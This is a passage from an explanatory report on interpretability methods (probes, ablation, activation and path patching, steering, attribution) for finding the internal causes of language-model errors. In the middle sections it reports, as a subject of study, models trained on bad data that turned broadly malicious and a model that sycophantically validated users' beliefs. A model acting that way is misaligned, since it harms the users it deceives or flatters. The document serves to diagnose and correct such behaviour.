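The audit gives some support to the idea that several features carry the same information. The ten strongest features were almost tied, with d between 2.66 and 2.93, and all were almost inactive on successes. Using all ten predicted failure no better than using the first alone, which suggests that they all respond to the same word. If so, deleting one would leave nine others carrying the same information. This doesn't show whether later layers use that information, and ablating all ten together would be a better test of that. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations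 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found a similar pattern in an image classifier. Suppressing any one of eight selected features never changed the classifier's answer, while blurring parts of the image had much larger effects.

The researchers conclude in the audit that feature 17,491 is not a "sufficient cause" at this layer, but their ablation, which removed the feature, tested whether it is necessary for the failure. To test sufficiency, they would have had to add the feature to prompts that the model gets right, such as ones ending "gave a drink to", and see whether the model then failed. The audit doesn't include this test, so the feature could still be sufficient. The ablation does rule out the simplest explanation, that the failures depend on this one feature at this one layer.

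The second control tested whether the SAE was needed to predict failures. Moghadasi and Ghaderi trained simple classifiers on part of the data, tested them on the rest, and scored them by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Classification scored 0.927 with the 100 strongest SAE features and 0.929 with the 768 raw values of the residual stream. The SAE therefore named the signals but did not improve prediction.

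Searching the prompts for the word "keys" would have predicted the model's failures as well as the audit's best feature did, with no access to the model. That feature, 17,491, had an AUC of 0.839 on its own. The search would flag 42 of the 61 failures and 3 of the 239 successes, giving an AUC of 0.5 + (42/61 − 3/239)/2, or about 0.838. The raw activations scored higher, but other words may explain some of their advantage, since failure rates for the remaining seven objects ranged from 0% to 16.2%.

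For the third control, the researchers generated the prompts with five different random seeds, including the original one. Feature 17,491 came first in only one of the five runs. The result is less damaging because the features that replaced it were second, third and fifth in the original ranking, and a new sample of prompts can easily reorder ten features that are almost tied. The control did not test whether a retrained SAE would contain the same features, because all five runs used the same SAE.

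A real internal cause could fail both of the last two controls. Raw activations contain everything the SAE receives, so they should predict failure about as well as the SAE's features do, even when one of those features is the cause. And if ten features jointly caused the failures, their order could still change from run to run.

The effect of the word itself persisted across the five runs, with the model failing on 75.0% to 93.3% of prompts with "the keys". The original run had the highest rate, so 93.3% probably overstates the typical effect. A tester could have made this behavioural finding by sorting the failures by object. The internal analysis still deserves some credit, because the researchers had not designed the prompts to compare objects and noticed the effect only during the analysis. A feature's label can suggest which of a prompt's many properties is worth testing.

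It is not yet known why "the keys" causes failures, and the first check is again behavioural. The audit's strict scoring counts even a continuation such as "the" as a failure. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gives the right name an average probability of only 49% on prompts of this kind, though this is almost always higher than the probability it gives the wrong name, so much of the remaining probability must go to other words. "The keys to the" is a common English phrase, so the model may often have continued with "the". If so, the researchers' first explanation would account for a name-tracking error that the model did not make. Anyone can check this using the model's predictions, which Moghadasi and Ghaderi released. Objects can also affect the choice between names, since Zhang and colleagues later traced some wrong names back to the object word.

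### What a probe can show

A probe is a classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations. The audit's classifiers are probes for failure. Other probes have tested for parts of speech, the sentiment of a review or the location of a city. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the model uses that information.

A probe at layer 8 may detect the word "keys" only because the word's original vector is still part of the residual stream. The word affects the answer only if later layers respond to it in a way that changes the logits. The probe is trained on the activations and the property, but not on what later layers do.

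Probes can also find patterns that are not there. When there are more dimensions than examples, as in the audit (768 dimensions and 300 examples), a linear classifier can almost always separate the examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Testing the probe on prompts it has not seen, as Moghadasi and Ghaderi did, exposes this overfitting but not confounding, because the confounder is present in the new prompts too.

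Experiments confirm that a unit can carry information without the model relying on it. *Much Easier Said than Done* examined units that probes had identified as highly selective, meaning that they respond strongly to particular categories. Removing these units reduced performance only slightly, and only in some cases. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tests SAEs on a small artificial model whose true features are known. A direction and its exact opposite match a true feature equally well, but they have different effects when added to the model. In one check, steering in the wrong direction produced a measured effect of exactly zero, even though the SAE had found the right feature. A correlational match therefore doesn't establish whether a direction affects the model's behaviour or which way to steer along it.

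A correlate is enough for some purposes. A developer who wants a warning before a model fails does not need to know the cause, but the warning works only as long as the correlation holds. Moghadasi and Ghaderi caution that most of their probes' accuracy comes from one word, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the probes would work in a product whose users never mention keys.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

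In 2009, neuroscientists placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Using standard analyses of the time, they found brain regions that seemed to respond. They used the result to argue that researchers should correct for multiple tests, since a scan measures so many locations that some will appear active by chance.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that research on AI models has the same problem in a broader form. Their equivalent of the salmon is an untrained network whose parameters are random numbers. They review evidence that probes, SAEs and even some causal methods produce plausible explanations of such networks. Correcting for multiple tests does not remove these results, because many of the patterns are real. The mistake is attributing them to something the network learned.

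In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random parameters. A language model wrote a description of each sampled feature, then used it to judge which texts the feature was active in. In many settings, the descriptions worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. They worked no better than chance in a control where each word received a new random vector every time it appeared.

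One possible explanation for that control's result is that language is already sparse, since any one text contains only a few of all possible words and topics. Suppose an input vector is x = Dz, where z is a long list of numbers, most of them zero, and the columns of D are the directions of the underlying concepts. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W produces Wx = (WD)z. The directions change, but the same few entries of z are nonzero, so an SAE can still find features that correspond to them. Real layers are not purely linear, but in small simulations Heap and colleagues found that random nonlinear layers also keep this sparse structure and may even make it sparser. They do not settle whether preserving or increasing sparsity matters more in full-sized models.

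In random networks, SAE features at every depth tended to respond to one token or a handful of them, while in trained networks the features of later layers responded to a wider range. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that a good description score does not show that a feature reflects learned computation, not that SAEs find nothing in trained models. The label of feature 17,491 has an average score of 96 out of 100, yet on the audit's prompts the feature did little more than detect a word.

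Even an SAE that has learned very little can score well. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model but fixed parts of the SAE at or near random values. These restricted SAEs nearly matched ordinary ones on the quality of feature descriptions (0.87 against 0.90) and on probing with a few features (0.69 against 0.72). They did as well at targeted edits of the model's outputs (0.73 against 0.72). The editing result is the most troubling for root-cause analysis, because it means a successful edit does not show that the SAE has found the model's own concepts.

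### Choosing what to compare with

These results suggest judging an internal finding against what the same method yields when the supposed explanation cannot be true. Each comparison tests a different claim:

| Compare the finding with | What a tie would suggest |
|---|---|
| A search for words in the prompt | The activations add no predictive power |
| A probe on raw activations | The SAE adds labels but no predictive power |
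| The same analysis with shuffled failure labels | The method finds correlates in noise |
| The same network with random parameters | The signal does not depend on training |
| An SAE with random parts | The score does not depend on what the SAE learned |

Méloux and colleagues turn the comparison with random networks into a formal test. A researcher applies the method to the trained network and to B random versions of it. If k of the random versions score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1). With 20 random versions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The test often takes little compute, because none of the random networks needs training.

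They tried the test on three kinds of probe, with 100 random networks each time. At every layer of BERT, probes for the sentiment of film reviews did far better than guessing, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random networks. Probes for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers. Probes for the locations of places clearly beat those on random networks in the final layers of a small Pythia model, although much of the geographical information was already in the vectors for the place names.

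A trained model may use a property even if that property can be decoded just as well from a random network. Words such as "terrible" reveal a review's sentiment before any layer has processed them, and BERT may well use that information. Méloux and colleagues give the same warning about parts of speech. Their random-network baseline measures what training added to the information already in the input. Testing whether the model uses that information requires an intervention.

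To make this comparison for the audit, a researcher could feed the same 300 prompts to a GPT-2 small with random parameters, train an SAE on that network's activations, and look for features that correlate with the trained model's failures. "Keys" is a distinct token, so some feature of the random network would probably respond to it and predict the failures about as well as feature 17,491 did. That feature could not have caused the failures, because it would belong to a different network.

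## How do interventions test whether a component causes an error?

Researchers test whether a component causes an error by changing its activation while the model runs and checking whether the output changes. The prompt, the parameters and everything the model computed earlier stay the same, so any difference in the output comes from the intervention. This avoids the problem in the audit of GPT-2 small, where the word "keys" could account for both the feature's activity and the failures. The methods differ mainly in what they replace the original activation with, which determines what causal claim the result supports.

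### Removing a component

Ablation removes a component's contribution to test whether the component was necessary for an error. Later layers still need some input, though, so the researcher has to choose a replacement value:

| Method | Replacement value | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | Everything the component adds, including any constant part |
| Mean ablation | The component's average over a set of reference prompts | Only what varies across those prompts |
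| Resample ablation | The component's value on another prompt | What is specific to this prompt, at the price of adding what is specific to the other |

Wang and colleagues used mean ablation in GPT-2 small after finding that zero ablation gave noisy results. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the average activation as a constant. For example, if a head's output in some direction always lies between 9 and 11, setting it to zero removes far more than the variation between prompts.

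The result of mean ablation depends on which prompts are averaged. Ordinary prompts for the name task always repeat one name, so their average would still contain information about the repetition. Wang and colleagues removed this information by averaging over sentences with three different names. They took a separate average for each sentence template to preserve information about grammar.

A replacement value can also give later layers false information. If a researcher copies in a value from a sentence about Alice, the model may fail because of that false information rather than because the true information is missing. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calls this effect spoofing. To address it, the paper searches for the constant replacement value that harms the model's performance least, and attributes any further harm from other values to spoofing.

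Ablation experiments also need a control, since removing almost anything may disturb a model. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) gives an example. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, sometimes corrects itself mid-answer after researchers disturb its activations. It did so less often when they set 26 selected features to zero. As a control, they zeroed random features that were active about as often and as strongly. The rate of self-correction then rose from 3.8% to 4.2%, a change within the margin of error, so the earlier reduction was specific to the selected features.

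### Copying activations between runs

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from a run that had a different outcome. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the method as three runs. To study an error, a researcher runs the model on a prompt it gets right and saves the activations, runs it on a similar prompt it gets wrong, and then repeats the failing run with one activation replaced by its saved value.

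For GPT-2 small's errors with "Mary had a good day", the version with "John had a good day" is a natural partner, since it differs by one word and the model rarely fails on it. A researcher could save the output of the S-inhibition heads on the John version and copy it into a failing run on the Mary version. The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose the logit difference between the right and the wrong name is 3.0 in the good run, −1.0 in the failing run and 2.0 after patching. The share of the gap that the patch recovers is:

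(patched − failing) / (good − failing) = (2.0 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 3/4 = 75%

Before the patch, the right name was about 0.37 times as probable as the wrong one (e^−1). Afterwards, it was about 7.4 times as probable (e^2). A patch that merely damaged the model might make the two names equally probable, which would bring the logit difference to 0 and count as recovering 25% of the gap. A recovery of 75% is much higher than that.

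The researcher can also copy the activation from the failing run into the good one. Suppose the logit difference then falls from 3.0 to 1.0. The faulty signal accounts for half the gap, but the model still gives the right name. In this example, the signal is necessary for the error but not sufficient. Counting only right and wrong answers would have shown no effect. This is one reason *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) favours the logit difference for exploratory work.

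Heimersheim and Nanda say that copying from the good run tests sufficiency and copying from the failing run tests necessity. They are explaining right answers. When the aim is to explain an error, the labels change places:

| Copy | If the output follows, for the right answer | If the output follows, for the error |
|---|---|---|
| Good run into failing run | The healthy activation is sufficient to restore it | The faulty activation was necessary |
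| Failing run into good run | The healthy activation was necessary | The faulty activation is sufficient to produce it |

Testing in only one direction can miss a cause. Suppose two components are faulty in the failing run. If the right answer requires both to work, restoring one doesn't correct the error because the other is still faulty, but copying either fault into a good run produces the error. If either component alone can produce the right answer, restoring one corrects the failing run, but copying one fault into a good run has no effect because the other component compensates. Backup heads in real models behave roughly like the second case, although they compensate only in part. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups made up for about 70% of a lost contribution, so the remaining 30% was still visible.

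A successful patch also doesn't show where the error began. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head carries "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Copying the neuron's output from a correct run into a failing run restores "Prize" even if the fault was in the head, because the head worked in the correct run. To find the fault, the researcher has to patch earlier components too.

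The choice of prompts limits what patching can find. Patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" can reveal components that deal with the landmark, but not those that register the language, because both prompts are in English. Zhang and Nanda compared such word swaps with adding random noise to the vectors of the key words. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a peak in the middle layers two to five times as high as swaps did. They recommend swaps because noise can push the model into states it never enters on real text.

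### Testing one route at a time

When a researcher patches a head, every later component that reads its output receives the new value. Path patching sends the new value along chosen connections and keeps the old value everywhere else. Wang and colleagues introduced the technique to trace GPT-2 small's circuit backwards from the answer. They first replaced each head's direct contribution to the logits. Replacing the contribution of three heads, the name movers, sharply lowered the logit difference. They then found the S-inhibition heads by replacing what each earlier head sent to the name movers' queries.

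Path patching can show whether a head affects the answer only through a second head, or directly, while the second head receives its output and amplifies or dampens the effect. Ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases. With path patching, changing only the direct connection affects the answer only in the second case. For the error with Mary's good day, this would show whether the S-inhibition heads' signal causes the error through the name movers, as the proposed mechanism implies, or in some other way.

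Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to test a whole explanation at once. The researcher lists the paths that supposedly matter and feeds all the others with values from an unrelated prompt. If the explanation is complete, the output should not change. The score is:

proportion explained = 1 − (average change in output) / (average change under a baseline)

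Researchers tested the method on induction heads in a small transformer with two attention layers. The baseline was the claim that no path through the induction heads matters. The widely accepted account of these heads, stated as a list of paths, explained only 28.2% of their effect on ordinary text. Adding paths by which first-layer heads pass on information about nearby tokens raised this to 48.6%.

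An average can also hide the cases that matter for studying errors. If an explanation holds on 99% of prompts and the model fails on the other 1%, the explanation will score very well but explain none of the failures. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest using the largest unexplained change instead of the average when studying rare failures.

### Pushing along a direction

Steering changes the activations from a to a + αd, usually at every token, where d is a feature's direction and α is the strength. Researchers add the direction in a model that behaves well to test whether the feature is sufficient for a failure, and subtract it in a model that misbehaves to test whether the feature is necessary. Both tests are less strict than patching, because the researcher chooses α, while patching uses activations that the model itself computed. If α is large enough, steering may produce behaviour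 that the feature never causes at its natural strength.

OpenAI used steering to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or false health advice, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) ranked 2.1 million SAE features of GPT-4o by how much their activity rose after the harmful training, then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000. Steering too strongly makes a model produce nonsense, so they adjusted the strength to keep incoherent answers to at most 10%. Ten features stood out, and the strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", made GPT-4o misbehave when added and suppressed misbehaviour in the harmfully trained models when subtracted. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona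 Features* (2026) applied the same two-way test and 10% cap to models from other developers, including Google's Gemma 2.

The shortlist is the weak point, because steering and grading all two million features is impractical and any cause outside the top 1,000 never gets a causal test. Features are ranked by how much their activity rises, but a large rise doesn't imply a large effect on the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) distinguishes features that reflect the input from features that drive the output, and finds that input features steer poorly even when their labels fit the goal. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise finds that choosing features by highest correlation score is not the best way to steer. The ranking also leaves out features whose activity falls. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features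 suppress emergent misalignment* describes several such features and links them causally to good behaviour.

### Estimating two million effects at once

Dupré la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, proposed a shortlist based on estimated causal effects. Their method starts from mean ablation. Take a prompt and a completion C, the text with which the model continued it. The log-loss L is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to C, so it rises as C becomes less likely. Let aₜ be the activation vector at token t of the prompt, dᵢ the direction of feature i, and ā the average activation over a large set of prompts. The strength of the feature at that token is roughly the projection aₜ·dᵢ. Setting it to its average changes the loss by:

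ΔL = L(with aₜ·dᵢ set to ā·dᵢ) − L(unchanged)

If ΔL is positive, removing what is unusual about the feature makes C less likely, so the feature was helping to produce C. Measuring ΔL exactly takes a separate run for every feature. For 35 pairs of completions and two million features, that is 140 million runs for a single token position.

A first-order Taylor approximation avoids those runs. It assumes that a curve is straight near the current point, so that L(x + h) ≈ L(x) + h·L′(x). Here x is the feature's current strength and h is the distance to its average, (ā − aₜ)·dᵢ. The slope L′ is gₜ·dᵢ, where gₜ is the gradient, the list of rates at which the loss changes with each entry of aₜ. Substituting these gives the attribution:

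ΔL ≈ −(gₜ·dᵢ) × ((aₜ − ā)·dᵢ)

Suppose a feature has a strength of 6 on this prompt and 1 on average, and the slope is −0.4. The attribution is −(−0.4) × (6 − 1) = 2.0. Setting the feature to its average should raise the loss by 2.0, making the completion about 7.4 times less probable.

This method saves computation because a single backward pass, which is also used in training, gives the gradient gₜ for all tokens at once. Each feature then needs only two vector multiplications. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* introduced the idea as a fast substitute for activation patching. *AtP* (2024) explains that this version uses two forward passes and one backward pass to estimate the effect of every component on a pair of prompts. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) applied attribution patching to SAE features.

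The two factors in the formula distinguish a feature that could cause an output from one that did. The slope measures how much the completion's probability would respond to a change in the feature. A feature with a slope of −2.0 can steer the model strongly towards the completion, but if its strength on this prompt is average, its attribution is zero and it did not contribute. The feature in the example above has a much weaker slope, but it contributed because it was unusually active. Dupré la Tour and Mossing therefore recommend using the slope to find features to steer with, and attribution to find what produced a given completion. They advise using completions that the model itself wrote, since the aim is to explain what it did. A feature that normally makes C unlikely also has a positive attribution when it is less active than average, because both factors change sign.

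To isolate the bad behaviour, they sample a bad and an acceptable completion from the same prompt, subtract one attribution from the other, and average over tokens and pairs. Because a language model reads from left to right, its activations on the prompt are identical for both completions. The difference therefore comes entirely from the slopes and identifies features already active in the prompt that favour the bad completion over the acceptable one. Features that become active only while the model is writing its answer do not affect the score.

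### When the straight line fails

The approximation is good only if the slope stays roughly constant between the feature's current strength and its average. Suppose a later step computes 1/(1 + e^−x), an S-shaped curve that flattens out at 1. At x = 6 its value is 0.998 and its slope is only 0.0025, so the estimated drop in output from moving x to an average of 0 is 0.015. The real drop is about 0.50, over 30 times as large. Attribution can therefore miss a feature that is so active that small changes to it barely affect the output, even if removing it would change the output a lot. One remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope over several points between the two strengths, which requires more passes through the model.

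Errors also occur in the other direction. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and measured effects for connections between components and found a weak match (R² = 0.27), with estimates about twice the real effects. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the response of later layers rather than to the patched component. For the five most important components, the error averaged 7% to 69% of the range of true effects, depending on the model and the task. One head in GPT-2 small ranked 7th by its true effect on the name task but 27th by attribution.

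Researchers can reduce the error in attribution patching estimates by intervening on a few components and measuring the effects exactly. In a GPT-2 example from *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Using the errors found in a measured sample to correct the other estimates reduced the error on single prompts by up to 26% with the same amount of compute. Comparing attribution methods with each other is not a substitute for measurement. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found that agreement between methods did not track agreement with measured effects.

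Even so, attribution predicts the effects of interventions much better than correlation does. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested both on four models with up to 9 billion parameters. In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a correlational method ranked first barely changed this probability, while removing the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Gradient-based attribution had predicted both results closely. They chose this example for illustration, but the wider results were similar. When removing a feature had any effect, the gradient predicted its direction in 91–97% of cases, against 17–35% for a linear probe. The probe scored below chance because it read only the last token. It therefore often predicted no effect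 for features active elsewhere, and Guo and colleagues counted those predictions as wrong.

### OpenAI's two case studies

Dupré la Tour and Mossing used attribution only to choose candidate features, then tested each one by steering. They first studied a model that OpenAI had trained to give inaccurate health information and that had become broadly misaligned. They collected 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned completions and selected the 100 features with the largest difference in attribution. Many of these features were associated with words such as "fraudulent", "hacker" and "immoral". They also collected 148 pairs for a second model, which sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have.

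In both cases, the researchers subtracted each feature chosen by attribution from the misbehaving model and added it to a separate, well-behaved one. GPT-5 graded the results in the first case. For comparison, they repeated the test with the 100 features whose activity differed most between the two models, the selection rule from OpenAI's earlier work. More of the features chosen by attribution could steer the behaviour in either direction, and their average effect was larger. Many of them had effects outside the range typical of random features, so the disturbance that any steering causes does not fully explain the result.

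Attribution did better in this comparison, but the two methods differed in what they compared as well as in their use of gradients. Attribution compared bad and acceptable completions from one model, while the activation method compared two models. Training on false health advice may change many features unrelated to malice, and all of them would count as activation differences. Attribution's advantage could therefore come from the better-matched comparison as well as from the use of gradients.

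Guo and colleagues provide a fairer test because they applied all their selection rules to one model at a time. Ablating sets of features chosen by attribution had larger effects than ablating sets chosen by correlation in every combination of model and task, and larger effects than ablating sets chosen by the difference in average activity, the rule closest to OpenAI's older one, in most combinations. The tasks were simple ones such as naming capitals and subtracting numbers, so the result supports using gradients in general but does not show how much they contributed in OpenAI's two cases. Working with one model also lets an investigator build the shortlist without a well-behaved counterpart to the model that failed.

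### A specific cause or a general lever?

The same feature had the largest attribution difference in both case studies. It also induced each behaviour more strongly than any other candidate, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. These are presumably percentage points, since the separate model steered towards misalignment had shown none beforehand. The feature is most active on heated political argument, and the words most closely associated with it include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". Dupré la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature and write that it "causes both phenomena".

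One feature can cause two failures. It might instead make the model's language so extreme that almost any test of good conduct would register a problem. Steering can't distinguish these possibilities, because adding the feature would produce both failures in either case.

The attribution result is better evidence for a cause. Dupré la Tour and Mossing computed it from completions the models wrote without steering, so a high score suggests the feature was active on those prompts and made the bad completions more likely. But the score is an approximation, and ranking first among two million features doesn't show how much of either failure the feature explains.

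The steered text suggests that the feature can induce the error without being its usual cause. GPT-5 described the text as provocative and incendiary, often with violent rhetoric, whereas a model can wrongly validate a user's beliefs in a gentle tone. If the induced failures don't resemble the natural ones, the feature is probably producing them in a different way. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues compared induced and natural failures for emergent misalignment. Steering with the toxic persona increased recommendations to break the law but not factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature increased factual errors. No single feature reproduced the mix of misbehaviour in any of the harmfully trained models, which suggests that several features contributed in each case.

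"General lever" is therefore the safer description of the provocative feature, although the feature can still be part of the cause if training has made it more active. To measure how much it contributes, a researcher could hold the feature at its average activation in each misbehaving model and count how many of the original failures remain. With the feature still held, the researcher could also ask the same model for a fiery campaign speech. If the failures disappear and the speech is as fiery as before, the feature is a fairly specific cause. If the speech also becomes less fiery, the feature controls the model's tone, and the researcher still has to explain why the model used that tone where it did harm.

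## Why can a successful intervention still support a wrong explanation?

An intervention shows how an output responded to a change inside the model. To explain a failure, a researcher must also establish that the model relies on the changed component when nobody interferes with it. A researcher can therefore run the experiment correctly and still draw the wrong explanation from it.

### A real cause can look idle

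Removing an important component sometimes has little effect because later components compensate for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues observed this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time while the model completed factual statements. After some replacements, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer than usual. Late MLP layers, which often lower the score of the model's preferred token, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout produced the backup heads in GPT-2 small, but the Chinchilla model compensated even though it was trained without dropout.

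Researchers now call this effect self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it by comparing what a head adds directly to the right token's logit with how far that logit falls when the head is removed. If the head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. They attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to rescaling. Before computing the logits, the model scales the residual stream to a standard size. Removing a head's output usually shrinks the stream, so the scaling enlarges everything that remains, including other contributions to the right answer.

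In its simplest form, the counterfactual theory of causation holds that one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies a standard counterexample to neural networks. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at once. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so the theory implies that neither throw caused it to break. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In a related case, pre-emption, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle if hers had missed.

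Mueller classifies backup heads as a form of pre-emption. A search that ablates one component at a time will miss a backup head until the researcher has removed the component it backs up. Overdetermination is harder to detect because the researcher doesn't know which components to remove together. But Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated overdetermination in a large language model. Similar components usually add to each other's effects, so removing any one of them has some effect.

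Mueller also warns against assuming that causation carries through a chain. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking, and the ducking caused the survival, but the boulder did not cause the survival. A researcher who traces an error backwards one step at a time can reach a component that affects the next step but not the error. Changing that component and checking the final output will reveal this.

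*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) offers a remedy for pre-emption. The researchers measure the effect of ablating each head in the intact model and again after removing the known components, then look for heads whose effect has grown. In GPT-2 small, they removed the three name movers and ranked the other heads by this growth. The ranking identified the eight known backups with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUC fell to about 0.40, so damage in general does not explain the result. A researcher studying an error could remove the suspected cause on failing prompts and look for components whose effect on the wrong answer has grown.

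Not every mechanism has such a backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes circuits that distinguish living from non-living things. After removing each circuit, the researchers searched again and found almost nothing in any of four models, although the search could have missed a backup spread over many components.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute that backups switch on at all. They argue that some components always oppose a signal in proportion to its strength, so removing the signal also removes the opposition. Suppose a head adds 10 to a logit and a later component subtracts 0.7 times whatever the head adds. Removing the head lowers the logit by only 3. A researcher who expected a drop of 10 would attribute the other 7 to self-repair, although the later component follows the same rule as before.

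To test this, they weakened a truth signal by degrees in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters while the models judged statements true or false. A component that switches on should respond only beyond some threshold, but 68 of 81 later directions responded in proportion to the change, and straight lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at others. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the name task also fitted this pattern, so there may still be some true backups. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect in ordinary runs. In five of seven model families, though not in GPT-2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added.

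If the opposition is permanent, a weak ablation result correctly measures the effect of removing the head. In the example, removal would change the logit by only 3, which is what a developer deciding whether to remove the head needs to know. The result misleads only if the developer also takes it as a measure of how much the head writes.

### A patch can open a route that the model does not use

Whole heads and layers carry many signals at once, so researchers often patch a single direction inside them. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains such a direction until copying activations along it from one run to another changes the output as intended. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a direction can pass this test even though the model does not normally use it.

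Their smallest example is a network that copies its input. Given a number x, it computes three hidden values, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and then the output 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x. Only h₃ carries the input through to the output. The value h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Changing h₂ would change the output, but h₂ is always zero, so the researchers call it dormant.

Suppose we patch a run with x = 1 using activations from a run with x = 5, but only along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), because the patch splits the difference in h₁ equally between h₁ and h₂. The output becomes 0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5. This matches the output of the x = 5 run, even though h₃, the only value that normally affects the output, is still 1.

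Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to search an MLP layer for the signal that marks the position of the repeated name. Wang and colleagues had found that this layer contributes little. Patching one direction in it removed 46.7% of the logit difference between the right and wrong names, while patching the whole layer increased the difference by 8%. Such directions are probably common, because MLP layers contain many dimensions that vary without affecting the output. This layer computes 3,072 internal values but passes on only 768 combinations of them, so at least three-quarters of its dimensions have no effect.

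Their remedy is to delete the part of the direction that the layer's output ignores and patch again. In the MLP layer, the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. A direction they found in the residual stream passed the test, with its effect falling only from 140.7% to 127.5%. (Above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name.)

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these directions as facts about how networks represent information. They applied the deletion test to h₃, the direction in the copying network that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine. Its effect fell to 20%, so the test would reject it too. This drop occurs because the part of the direction left after deletion is shorter than the original. If that part is restored to full length, it keeps the whole effect, but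 so does what remains of the "illusory" direction, because the output depends on only one combination of the three values. Either way, the deletion test does not identify the genuine direction in this small network.

Wu and colleagues also point out that the patch in GPT-2 small changed the preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues argue, however, that several components usually share a signal, so a component that shifts half the logit difference still matters. Either way, a direction that is dormant in ordinary runs can't have caused an error in an ordinary run.

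Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how patching part of a component can have more effect than patching the whole. They prove that if a researcher splits an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up to approximately the effect of patching all of it. A part can therefore have more effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. In the copying network, patching along the sum of h₁ and h₂ adds 4 to the output and patching along their difference subtracts 4, so patching h₁ and h₂ completely, which gives (5, 0, 1), leaves the output at 1.

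DAS tends to find such parts because its usual training rewards a larger effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a direction in the final state of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, to reverse its judgement of film reviews. Patching this direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire review. They then changed only the training objective, so that it aimed to match the effect of replacing the input rather than maximise the effect. Across fourteen models, this brought the effect of patching the final state close to that of replacing the input. They recommend comparing every trained direction with a patch of the whole state at the same place, which involves no training. By this standard, even Makelov and colleagues' successful direction deserves some caution, because its effect was 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for patching the whole residual stream.

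### The replacement value changes the answer

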